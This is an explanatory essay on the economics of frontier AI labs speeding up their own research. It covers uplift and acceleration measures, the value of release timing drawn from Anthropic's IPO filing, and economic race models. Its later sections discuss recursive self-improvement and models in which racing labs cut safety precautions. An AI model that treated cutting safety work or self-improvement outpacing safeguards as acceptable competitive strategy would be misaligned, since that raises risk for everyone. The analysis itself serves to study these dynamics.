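# Why frontier AI labs invest in faster internal research, and how this could speed up AI progress

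## How an AI lab turns money into better models

A *frontier lab* is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies earn money by selling access to their models, and each also runs a large research operation to find better ways of building the next model. Labs now spend heavily on making this research faster. They buy *compute* (computing power, counted in chips, operations or money) for experiments, bid for a small number of sought-after researchers, and give a growing share of research work to their own models. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that one was a few years away.

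This spending also matters outside the companies. If AI systems help build better AI systems, each generation might arrive sooner than the last, which is called *recursive self-improvement*. How likely this is depends on how the parts of a lab work together and which part slows the others down.

### From an idea to a release

For example, a researcher might suspect that a new filter to remove repetitive pages from web text would let a model learn as much from less training. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A promising idea goes through these stages several times, at rising cost, before it reaches a product.

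Proposing the filter takes only a researcher's time. Choosing it over a hundred other proposals is harder, because the lab cannot test them all. Researchers call the ability to choose well *taste*. Models have begun to help with these choices. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), in some cases beating human experts. Running a trained model uses *inference compute*, whether for a paying customer or for the lab's own staff.

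The lab then runs a small experiment. This involves collecting the text, writing the filter, and writing a program that trains one small model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered original. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with limited supervision, now do much of this work, so it now requires inference compute as well as people and data. The two training runs use *experimental compute*, the compute a lab uses to test ideas rather than to train a model for release.

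Suppose the model trained on the filtered text performs better. That is weak evidence about a model thousands of times larger, because a method's value can change with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that training methods have improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for frontier models. So the team repeats the comparison at several larger sizes, again relying on taste to decide whether to go on to the next. At this point, experimental compute becomes the main expense and waiting becomes a large part of the work.

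If the gain survives, the lab adds the filter, along with many other changes, to the recipe for its next large model. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, which takes a lot of data and *training compute*. It takes fewer people, but staff still have to monitor the run. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides a frontier lab's research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, following the model of O*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. The paper's "Run" category covers watching training, catching problems as they emerge, and keeping large clusters of machines healthy and quick to recover. Experiments use more of a lab's research compute than the final run does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's in 2024.

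*Post-training* then turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. The lab trains the model further on examples of good answers and uses reinforcement learning to reward successful attempts, such as code that passes its tests. This requires different data (problems, example answers and ways of grading them), some written by people and some generated by other models. Labs also test post-training methods in small experiments and scaled-up trials. The straight line from idea to product is a simplification, because tasks such as writing experiment code recur at every stage. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, decided against arranging its list by pre-training, post-training and inference.

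Before release, staff test what the model can do and choose its safeguards. A lab can release the same trained model in more than one form. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. After release, the lab uses inference compute both to answer customers' questions and for *internal deployment*, the use of its own models for its own work. Internal deployment often begins before the public release, so the new model may already be writing the code for the next filter when customers get access.

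### Productivity, efficiency, uplift and acceleration

*Research productivity* is how much a lab improves its models with a given amount of staff, compute and time. It rises when the same staff, using the same chips, find more improvements in a year. If a lab doubles its staff and chips and finds twice as many improvements in a year, its research productivity hasn't changed.

Nobody can count "useful improvement" directly, so a common stand-in is *algorithmic efficiency*, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a lab can match last year's test score with half of last year's compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. In their simplest illustration, the training needed to match the accuracy of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold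 a year. They add that a fuller account would also cover what models can do after training and how gains vary with scale.

*Uplift* is the factor by which AI tools raise the output of a person or a team, and it depends on which output is measured. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he still infers an uplift of more than two from coding agents, though some of his colleagues dispute the modelling. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast, but the median estimates of the change in the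 value of their work ranged from a factor of 1.4 to 2.

*Acceleration* is a rise in the rate at which models' capabilities improve. Uplift can be high without any acceleration. Suppose one round of experiments takes a researcher ten days, with four spent writing code and six spent waiting for training runs and thinking about the results. A tool that writes code ten times faster cuts the four days to 0.4 and the round to 6.4 days, which makes the researcher about 1.6 times faster. Now suppose that all the researcher's colleagues get the same tool, but the lab's experimental chips were already in constant use. The extra code has to wait for chips, so the lab runs as many experiments a month as before. Its models improve no faster unless researchers use the time they have saved to pick better experiments.

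*Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress?* reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies, who were asked to imagine that 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a human, replaced each employee, for 900 times the mental labour. It mainly concludes that compute for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck, though the extra thought could also yield significantly more insights. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* argues that, as of 2026, AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

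### Where to measure speed

Much of the disagreement about whether AI research has "sped up" comes from people measuring different things. Daniel Paleka's *Four views of AI automation* separates four levels: the model, the researcher, the lab and the economy.

A useful measure of a model is how much it can do unaided, ideally on research into its own successors. The best-known such measure is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR times human experts on a set of tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time each task takes a human. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR could not give a more precise figure because it considers measurements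 above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR (2026) changed its task suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Epoch AI raises the concern that the tasks leave out much of what makes research hard. Fine-tuning a small model is very different from coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear test of success. Paleka's own reservation is that, as of 2025, a model's skill at research implied little about progress in the next model, because so much else went into building it.

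The natural measure for a researcher is uplift, the gain in productivity on the core tasks of the job. Paleka objects that the person who produces this gain seldom benefits from it. Most researchers mainly improve models for general use and spend only a small part of their time automating their own work.

Paleka regards the lab as the right unit of analysis. A lab knows where its bottlenecks are, can record what its researchers do and train models to do the same, and can direct chips and staff towards its own productivity. Each such improvement leaves it better placed to make the next one. This is a good argument about causes, but the lab is the level outsiders see least, and Paleka knew of no public studies there. According to Mowshowitz, METR has since estimated that using AI makes Anthropic's internal AI research about 1.9 times faster. Chan and colleagues would like labs to track simple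 figures such as the number of researchers, how they divide compute between activities, and compute's share of research spending. A rise in that share could be a sign that machines are taking over work from people.

Paleka's widest level covers the whole field, where labs and researchers share ideas and earn the money for more chips, and the economy around it. Measures such as GDP depend on many abilities that are irrelevant to AI research, and on slow-moving institutions. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) measures the models themselves more directly. Epoch AI built it because individual benchmarks can't distinguish the best models once scores approach the maximum. The index combines each model's results on at least four benchmarks, from a pool of more than three dozen, into one number. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

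In Epoch AI's table of models up to the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the highest score, 162.5. Its 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which includes the 161.7 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, so the index is a poor way to tell which lab leads. An undated chart of Epoch's data by the website Globaia puts the frontier at 174.

How fast scores rise is more informative than any single score. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models* (models that work through a problem at length before answering), the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. The change to the faster rate was an acceleration, but steady progress at that rate is not a further acceleration, even if each new model looks impressive.

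### What a lab can buy

A lab that wants faster research has to decide where its next dollar will help most. Economists analyze this choice using *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that the elasticity of a lab's algorithmic improvements to its experimental compute is 0.4. Then 10% more experimental compute brings about 4% more improvement in a year. If the elasticity stays at 0.4, doubling the compute increases the yearly improvement by about 32% (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32).

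In practice, the elasticity is unlikely to stay constant. Experiments need both chips to run on and people or agents to plan them. Economists call such inputs *complements*. If a lab keeps adding only one of them, each extra unit helps less. In economists' models, elasticities of this kind also determine whether AI progress could keep speeding up on its own.

A lab can spend money on compute, people, or tools. More compute shortens the queue for experiments and allows larger tests. New hires contribute ideas and research taste, and they catch errors that tests miss. The tools today are mainly the lab's own models and the inference compute to run them as coding agents and research assistants.

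Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of a lab's total research effort as the average growth of these three inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. For example, a lab might spend 60% of its research budget on experimental compute, 30% on staff and 10% on running AI tools. If it increases the amount of compute by 10%, staff by 5% and AI tool use by 40%, research effort grows by 6 + 1.5 + 4, or 11.5%. AI tools contribute about a third of that growth, although they are the smallest part of the budget.

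A lab's total spending in dollars would not show what mix of compute and labor it buys, because the price of compute falls quickly while wages do not, so the same dollar buys a different mix each year. Data on how much goes to each input is also hard to find. Outside researchers have estimated how much labs spend on experiments and salaries, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on inference compute used for research. Experiments, research inference and customer use also draw on the same hardware, so a chip running a coding agent cannot run an experiment or serve a customer at the same time.

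## What faster research is worth to a lab

A lab spends money on compute, researchers and tools before the research they speed up pays off, and that research may never pay off. The lab can earn the money back by releasing a better model sooner, serving customers at lower cost, getting more out of compute it has already bought, raising capital on better terms, and selling the coding agents its own researchers use. These returns are easiest to see by looking at one lab at a time and assuming its rivals' release dates stay the same.

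Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. In October 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public, which would make it the first standalone frontier lab to do so. Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gave outsiders their first detailed view of how such a lab earns and spends money. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025, so its experience may not apply to a lab in a slower-growing market.

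### Why a month matters

By Epoch AI's count, the lead in AI capabilities changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader stayed ahead for about seven weeks. A lab that finishes a model a month late can therefore lose more than half the time it would have spent in the lead. The count depends on how near ties are treated, such as those at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and customers may not care about a lead that nobody can measure reliably.

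Prices are also falling while the lab is finishing its model. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier et al., Epoch AI, 2025) found that the price of matching a given test score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Even at a tenfold yearly fall, near the bottom of that range, a lab that releases a model with the same ability a month later has to sell it for about 17% less. This somewhat overstates the loss at the frontier, because the estimate uses the cheapest model that reaches each score, and some customers pay extra for the newest one.

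How much a lead is worth also depends on how easily customers can switch. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese business outlet's summary of Anthropic's IPO filing, reports that the company billed 83% of its 2025 revenue by usage. A customer who pays by usage can send the next request to another lab's model. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, a 2025 profile of Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei said that most of the company's revenue came from other companies building its Claude models into their own products. The profile concluded that Anthropic's success would depend on the strength of its technology. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, two customers supplied nearly a quarter of the company's 2025 revenue, and many large customers had no long-term contract.

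Anthropic's revenue in the summer of 2026 offers a rough test. It grew by about 140% from the first quarter to the second, but only about 45% from the second to the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) connects the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with competitors' models. Users disliked several versions of its Opus model, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. But he also mentions a data retention problem with another Anthropic model and a possible summer lull, and no company can keep more than doubling its revenue every quarter.

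Customers also didn't leave in large numbers. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's *net revenue retention* was about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Losing the lead seems to have affected revenue growth more than customer retention.

### The value of one month

In a hypothetical example, a lab is six months from releasing a model that will bring in $1 billion a month more than its current model would have, until a rival matches it. The lab expects that to happen seven weeks, or about 1.6 months, after its planned release. If it releases on schedule, it earns about $1.6 billion in extra revenue. If it releases a month sooner, it earns about $2.6 billion, or $1 billion more, because the rival's date hasn't changed.

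The month would be worth the same however far ahead the lab expected to be, whether two weeks or six months. Its value would change if the lab expected to be behind, or if the rival's date depended on the lab's own.

| When the rival matches the model | Extra revenue on schedule | Extra revenue one month sooner | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks after the planned release | $1.6 billion | $2.6 billion | $1 billion |
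| Two weeks before the planned release | none | about $0.5 billion | about $0.5 billion |
| Two months before the planned release | none | none | none |
| Seven weeks after the actual release, whenever that is | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion, a month earlier | about $0.02 billion in interest |

In the last row, the rival learns from the release itself, for example by studying what the new model can do. The lab then gets the same money a month sooner, which is worth only about $16 million at an interest rate of 1% a month. A lasting gain in speed would still increase the lab's earnings. If it could release a model every five months instead of every six, it would have 2.4 leads a year instead of two. Each lead is worth $1.6 billion, so the lab would earn about $640 million more a year.

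Return to the first row, where the month brings in $1 billion. The lab can't spend all of this on tools, because serving the extra customers costs money. Suppose that takes 40 cents of each dollar, leaving $600 million. The tools might also fail to save the month. If the lab gives them an even chance, their expected value is $300 million. Finally, the tools run on chips that could have served customers, and suppose those customers would have brought in $50 million after costs. The most the lab should pay for the tools is then $250 million. In general,

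maximum price = (chance of success × months saved × extra monthly revenue × share left after serving costs) − earnings given up elsewhere.

If the same tools also save time on the next model, the lab can pay more.

Saving one month in six is within the range of current estimates. Todd reports a guess by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, that Anthropic's models made its researchers about 1.6 times as productive in early 2026. Todd thinks this would make AI progress about 1.2 times as fast, since progress also needs compute. At that speed, six months of work takes five. The saving would probably be smaller, because coding agents can do little to shorten the final training run or the tests before release.

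The assumed $1 billion a month is also plausible for a company like Anthropic. At the end of October 2026, the company was earning revenue at an annual rate of about $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's report on the share sale, *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. That is about $6.8 billion a month, with roughly $0.8 billion added during October. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the increase came from a new model and how much came from new customers for older models.

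### Cheaper service and fuller use of chips

If a research team finds a way to produce the same answers with 10% less computation, the lab profits even if a rival has the better model. Anthropic's reported spending on compute and infrastructure works out at about $9.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Assuming, only to give a sense of scale, that half of that went on serving customers, the 10% saving would be worth about $500 million a quarter. The month's head start in the example was worth $600 million after serving costs, but only once, so an improvement that no customer notices can be worth more over a year than an early release.

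Rivals limit this return too. As they find similar savings, competition pushes prices down and more of the benefit goes to customers.

A lab's revenue per dollar of compute can change substantially. In *Anthropic's IPO*, Lorica (2026) calculates that Anthropic's revenue was about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure in early 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. This spending includes the cost of training new models. Better methods, higher prices and a different mix of products could all have contributed to the change, and Anthropic's accounts don't show how much of it came from research.

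The ratio then fell to about $1.72 in the third quarter. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, a report on the amended filing of November 2026, says Anthropic rented $5 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts, at a much higher price than under its multi-year deals. A method that frees up chips is worth more to such a lab than the lab's average costs suggest, because the lab can stop renting its most expensive chips first.

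The opposite problem is paying for idle chips. Anthropic must make many of its compute payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports Amodei as saying that a one-year error in his growth forecast could bankrupt the company. Once a lab has signed such contracts, it saves nothing by leaving the chips unused, so any method that gets more out of them adds to its income. One such method is software that can move jobs between different makes of chip. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic manages chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD as a single pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive.

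Faster research gives a lab more ways to respond to a bad forecast, such as a model that attracts enough demand to fill idle chips, or a cheaper way to serve customers when chips are short. Chips were short in the spring of 2026. Todd notes that the rental price of AI chips had risen by 30% in four months, after historically falling by about 30% a year.

### Capital and coding agents

Labs spend money on the next model long before it earns any, and the price of outside capital depends on what investors expect. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* reports that Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion that September, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. In the May round, investors paid $65 billion for about 6.7% of the company. At February's valuation, the same money would have bought about 17%.

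It is hard to say how much of this rise came from faster research. Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code and several new models over the same period, but investors could also have been responding to its fast-growing revenue. They also react to events outside any lab. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some financial details and while stock markets were falling.

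The lab should also avoid counting the same gain twice. A valuation already includes the profits investors expect from earlier releases and cheaper service. Fundraising adds a separate benefit only because the lab gets the money before it earns those profits, and on terms that leave its owners with a larger share.

A lab can sell its coding agents and also use them in its own work. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* credits Anthropic's early focus on coding with bringing it a steady stream of business customers. Inside the company, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80% of the code, up from less than 5% before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code. These are Anthropic's own figures and, like its count of merged code, they don't measure research.

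Because customers help pay to develop the agent, the lab's researchers get it for little more than the cost of running it. In early 2026, Todd estimated that cost at about 30 cents for a coding task that would take a person an hour and for which they would charge $30. At that price, the $250 million from the example would buy more than 800 million such tasks, far more than a lab's staff could usefully set or check. The price of agents is therefore unlikely to be limiting research at present. Compute for experiments and people's time to direct the work are scarcer.

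Selling the agents also gives a lab a reason to improve the abilities its own research needs. The same agent can be a product for software companies and a tool for the lab's own staff, whereas a lab building a model for lawyers would have to choose between the two uses.

### What Anthropic tells investors

A prospectus is better evidence of a company's strategy than a blog post or an interview, because investors can sue over false statements in it. But lawyers list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so a warning about competition is partly routine.

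In the draft that Reuters saw before the public filing, Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive (The Indian Express, *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*). The word "overlapping" suggests that work on the next model has to start before the current one is finished, so a delay to one release can delay when staff and chips become available for another.

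Mowshowitz goes further in his commentary on the public filing. He describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If Anthropic does make that claim, faster research is a condition of its survival rather than just one of several sources of profit. But this is a commentator's paraphrase in a list of takeaways, and it could easily have turned "could lose" into "will lose", so it is much weaker evidence than the sentence about release cadence.

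Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides the history of work at the company into stages, from people writing code on laptops to agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, "Closing the loop", agents could become capable enough to build and train models. Anthropic dates this stage "20XX?", so it is a possibility the company is preparing for rather than a scheduled product.

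According to Huxiu, the filing also lists recursive self-improvement as a risk. Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* reports a warning that AI-assisted research could improve models faster than the company can develop safety measures. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Its directors may therefore turn down a faster schedule that would be profitable.

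### Whether a lab keeps the value of its research

Anthropic tells investors that knowledge workers generate more than $40 trillion of economic value a year. Lorica replies that the revenue available to companies that sell AI models is much smaller, and that the more interesting question is how much of the value Anthropic can capture.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* gives a reason to expect low returns from research. Between 1988 and 2022, US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year. Official estimates attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to private companies' research. Publicly funded research added roughly the same amount, so all research explains only about a fifth of the growth. Investment in machines, buildings and other capital explains about half.

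Ordinary labour is a much larger target for automation than research. Epoch AI estimates that the elasticity of economic output to labour is about 0.6, probably around five times the elasticity to research. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. And a company that does research keeps only a small part of the benefit, because most of it is *spillover*, the benefit that goes to rivals or users.

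Research is also harder to automate than it looks. Epoch AI judged that only 6 of a medical scientist's 14 typical tasks can be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others involve laboratory work, equipment or directing long projects. An AI system that could do all 14 could probably do most other jobs too. Epoch AI concludes that labs will earn more from agents that browse the web and operate office software than from models that assist scientists.

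Epoch AI acknowledges that the historical figures could understate what research contributes. It therefore also considers the assumption, common among economists, that research drives all productivity growth beyond what extra labour and capital explain. Under that assumption, the elasticity of output to research spending is about 0.3, still only half the figure for labour.

Epoch AI's argument fits Anthropic's experience as advice on what to sell. According to Hindustan Times, much of the company's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. But it is a weak argument against a lab's spending on its own research. Epoch AI compares two uses of a finished model, research and ordinary work. A lab improving its model isn't choosing between them, because its research makes the model good enough to do ordinary work. Even if every customer used Claude for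 accounting and none for science, Anthropic would gain from finishing a better accounting model a month sooner.

Epoch AI discusses AI research separately and argues that shortages of compute for experiments will probably limit how much automation can speed it up. Such a limit would reduce the number of months a lab can save without changing the value of each month.

The point about spillovers is harder to answer. A lab can keep its methods secret while selling access to the model, but researchers change jobs, competitors publish similar ideas, and rivals can copy the model's answers. The seven-week median lead suggests that a lab's advantage from any one improvement disappears quickly.

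Fast imitation reduces a lab's total return but makes more of that return depend on timing. An extra month raises the earnings from a seven-week lead by 62%, but would raise those from a two-year lead by only about 4%. A drug company with a long patent loses little by finishing a few weeks late, but a frontier lab has no such protection. Spillovers therefore weaken the case for finishing the next model quickly less than they weaken the case for research whose value builds up over years, such as a gradual reduction in serving costs that rivals will soon match.

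### Replacing one's own product

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave another reason why a successful company might invest too little in research. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), he compared what a monopolist and a competitive industry would gain from an invention that lowers production costs. The monopolist already profits from the old method, so it gains only the difference between the old profit and the new. A newcomer has no old profit to lose, so it gains all of the new profit. Economists now call this the *replacement effect*.

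Suppose a lab's current model earns $3 billion a month after serving costs, and its next model would earn $4 billion, a gain of $1 billion a month. A newcomer with that next model would gain the full $4 billion if it could win the same customers, so it could pay up to four times as much to finish a month sooner. The earlier example already accounted for the lab's existing earnings, because it counted only the revenue that the new model added.

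Unlike Arrow's monopolist, a frontier lab usually can't rely on keeping its old profit if it does nothing. If a rival's release is about to cut the current model's earnings from $3 billion to $1 billion, the new model replaces only $1 billion, and the lab gains $3 billion from it. The faster a lab's existing product loses its value, the closer the lab's position is to a newcomer's. Since the median lead is seven weeks, the replacement effect probably does little to discourage a lab from developing its best model, even before considering how rivals respond to the lab's spending.

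The effect may be stronger within a lab's own range of models. Anthropic sells Claude in four tiers, so customers can switch to a cheaper tier when its model improves. If the cheaper model is half the price, they must use it twice as much to keep the lab's revenue steady. The lab may still gain if the cheaper model frees up scarce chips.

Google's models compete with Claude, but Google also earns money from Claude. Hindustan Times reports that Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google also rents computing power to Anthropic and keeps a fee when customers buy Claude through its cloud service. When Google wins a customer from Claude, it loses some of that income. OpenAI has no such income to lose, so other things being equal, finishing a model a month sooner is worth more to OpenAI than to Google.

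## How rivalry between labs raises spending on research speed

In the earlier example, finishing a model a month sooner was worth $1 billion to a lab whose rival kept to its own schedule. In practice, if one lab buys tools that save a month, its rival has a reason to buy them too, and once both have them, neither has gained on the other. Each lab may still have to buy them to avoid falling a month behind. Labs can't all capture the growing AI market, and a 2024 commentary from RAND, an American research organization, argued that the companies able to speed up AI research have the best chance of doing so.

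### A contest for one prize

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each lab's chance of winning equals its share of their combined research spending. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who analyzed it in 1980. If Lab A spends x and Lab B spends y, A's expected profit is

100 × x/(x + y) − x.

A loses the x it spends whether it wins or not. If both labs spend 10, each has an even chance of winning and expects a profit of 40. But one more unit of spending would raise A's chance from 50% to 52.4%, adding 2.4 to its expected prize for a cost of 1, and the same is true for B. Spending more raises A's expected profit until another unit adds exactly one unit to its expected prize, which happens when 100y/(x + y)² = 1. For two identical labs, that means spending 25 each, which leaves each with an expected profit of 50 − 25 = 25. Together they have spent half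 the prize, and their chances are the same as if they had spent 1 each. The website Missing Chapters has a calculator that gives the same result and lets readers change the number of players.

Both labs would do better by agreeing to spend 12.5 each, since each would then expect a profit of 37.5. But at that level, spending another unit raises a lab's expected prize by two units. If B keeps the agreement, A profits most by spending about 22.9, which gives it a 64.6% chance of winning and an expected profit of about 41.8. B's expected profit falls to 22.9, less than it would have been without any agreement. So each lab can gain by cheating and has to worry that the other will cheat.

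In the model in Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), a firm's spending determines its rate of discovery, meaning its chance of success in each period. If every dollar adds the same amount to that rate, a firm's chance of finishing first is its share of total spending, as in the contest above. Total spending also determines the average wait for a discovery. If a combined 50 leads to an average wait of one year, the agreed 25 leads to two, so the agreement saves the labs money but makes their customers wait longer for the better model.

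An agreement is easier to keep if the labs can watch each other and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms whose research could cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop as long as the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop, though competition may lead them to take the research further than a single firm would. If they find out too slowly, racing forever can become a stable outcome.

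### More rivals, leaders and followers

Adding labs to the contest makes each one spend less but raises the total. With n labs, each spends 100 × (n − 1)/n². That is 25 with two labs, 22.2 with three and 18.8 with four, while the total goes from 50 to 66.7 to 75. Loury also found in his model that more firms mean less research per firm but an earlier discovery. He found that firms duplicate each other's work and that, when outsiders can join freely, too many do.

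In Loury's model, firms pay for all their research at the start. *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) instead has firms pay as they go until one of them makes the discovery. This reverses Loury's result about spending per firm, and each firm now spends more when it has more rivals. A fast rival is likely to end the race soon, so a firm that spends at a high rate can expect to do so for less time, and a firm that goes slowly is more likely to lose.

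AI labs have both upfront and running costs. A multi-year chip contract resembles Loury's upfront payment, since the lab owes the money even if a rival wins. Moving chips and staff onto the next model resembles a running cost, because the lab can move them back. A new competitor could therefore make a lab more cautious about signing long contracts but more willing to use its existing chips for research.

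In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models labs that each choose how much of their compute to devote to making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but speed also adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab's stake. With the baseline numbers, each lab devotes 11% of its compute to this research when there are two labs, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four. These figures are illustrative, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three labs would arrive at 50%. The results also depend on the baseline assumption that, at a given research share, the industry's total risk is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab brings its own risk instead, the competitive incentive to speed up is strongest with three labs and weakens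 after that.

All these models assume the labs start level. When one is ahead, the follower may give up. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) describes a race between two players who know exactly how their efforts turn into progress. Who wins depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient and efficient it is, and how far it has to go. The eventual winner often behaves as if it had no rival, so a clear leader in such a race has no need to spend extra on speed.

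A very small lead can be enough to make a rival quit a research race. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), object that in Loury's model, and in Lee and Wilde's, past research has no effect on the present chance of discovery, so no firm can get ahead. In their own model, firms accumulate experience. If two firms can't both make money by staying in the race, and the one behind can never overtake, it drops out at once, even if it started only slightly later. The follower can have reason to stay if research has several stages, so that it can reach the next stage first, or if firms see each other's progress only after a delay, so that it can catch up before the leader reacts. Firms then compete hard while they are nearly level, and the follower gives up if it falls far enough behind.

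Both conditions hold in AI. Reasoning models opened a new stage of research in 2024, and labs can't see one another's unreleased work. Several labs can also earn money at once, which removes the main reason for a follower to drop out. This makes the industry closer to the races in *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), where progress depends partly on luck. In those races, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows.

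The economist Rasmusen contrasts "increasing dominance", in which the leader tries harder and tends to stay in front, with "action-reaction", in which the follower tries harder and the lead tends to alternate. The frequent changes of lead that Epoch AI counted resemble action-reaction, but they could also happen without followers trying harder. If two equally good labs release models in different months, each will take the lead whenever it releases one.

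### Gaining time by cutting safety work

A lab can also get ahead by spending less time on precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also have a level of "enmity", e, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

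Suppose there are two teams, neither knows either team's capability, and μ (how much capability matters relative to risk-taking) and e (the enmity between teams) both equal 1. If one team cuts its safety level, s, by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point, and each point is worth s. The cut also adds a point of disaster risk in the half of cases in which that team wins. The gain and loss balance when s is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With n teams, s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, so more teams or more enmity lower safety, while a higher μ raises it.

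The formulas that Armstrong and his co-authors derive give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In Armstrong's model, knowledge makes the race more dangerous, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble and a leader that sees a close rival has a reason to cut precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, seeing a rival's behavior instead helps both firms stop. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to one another afterwards, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can stop when they see the other stop. Whether openness makes a race safer therefore depends on whether labs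 can still change course after learning something.

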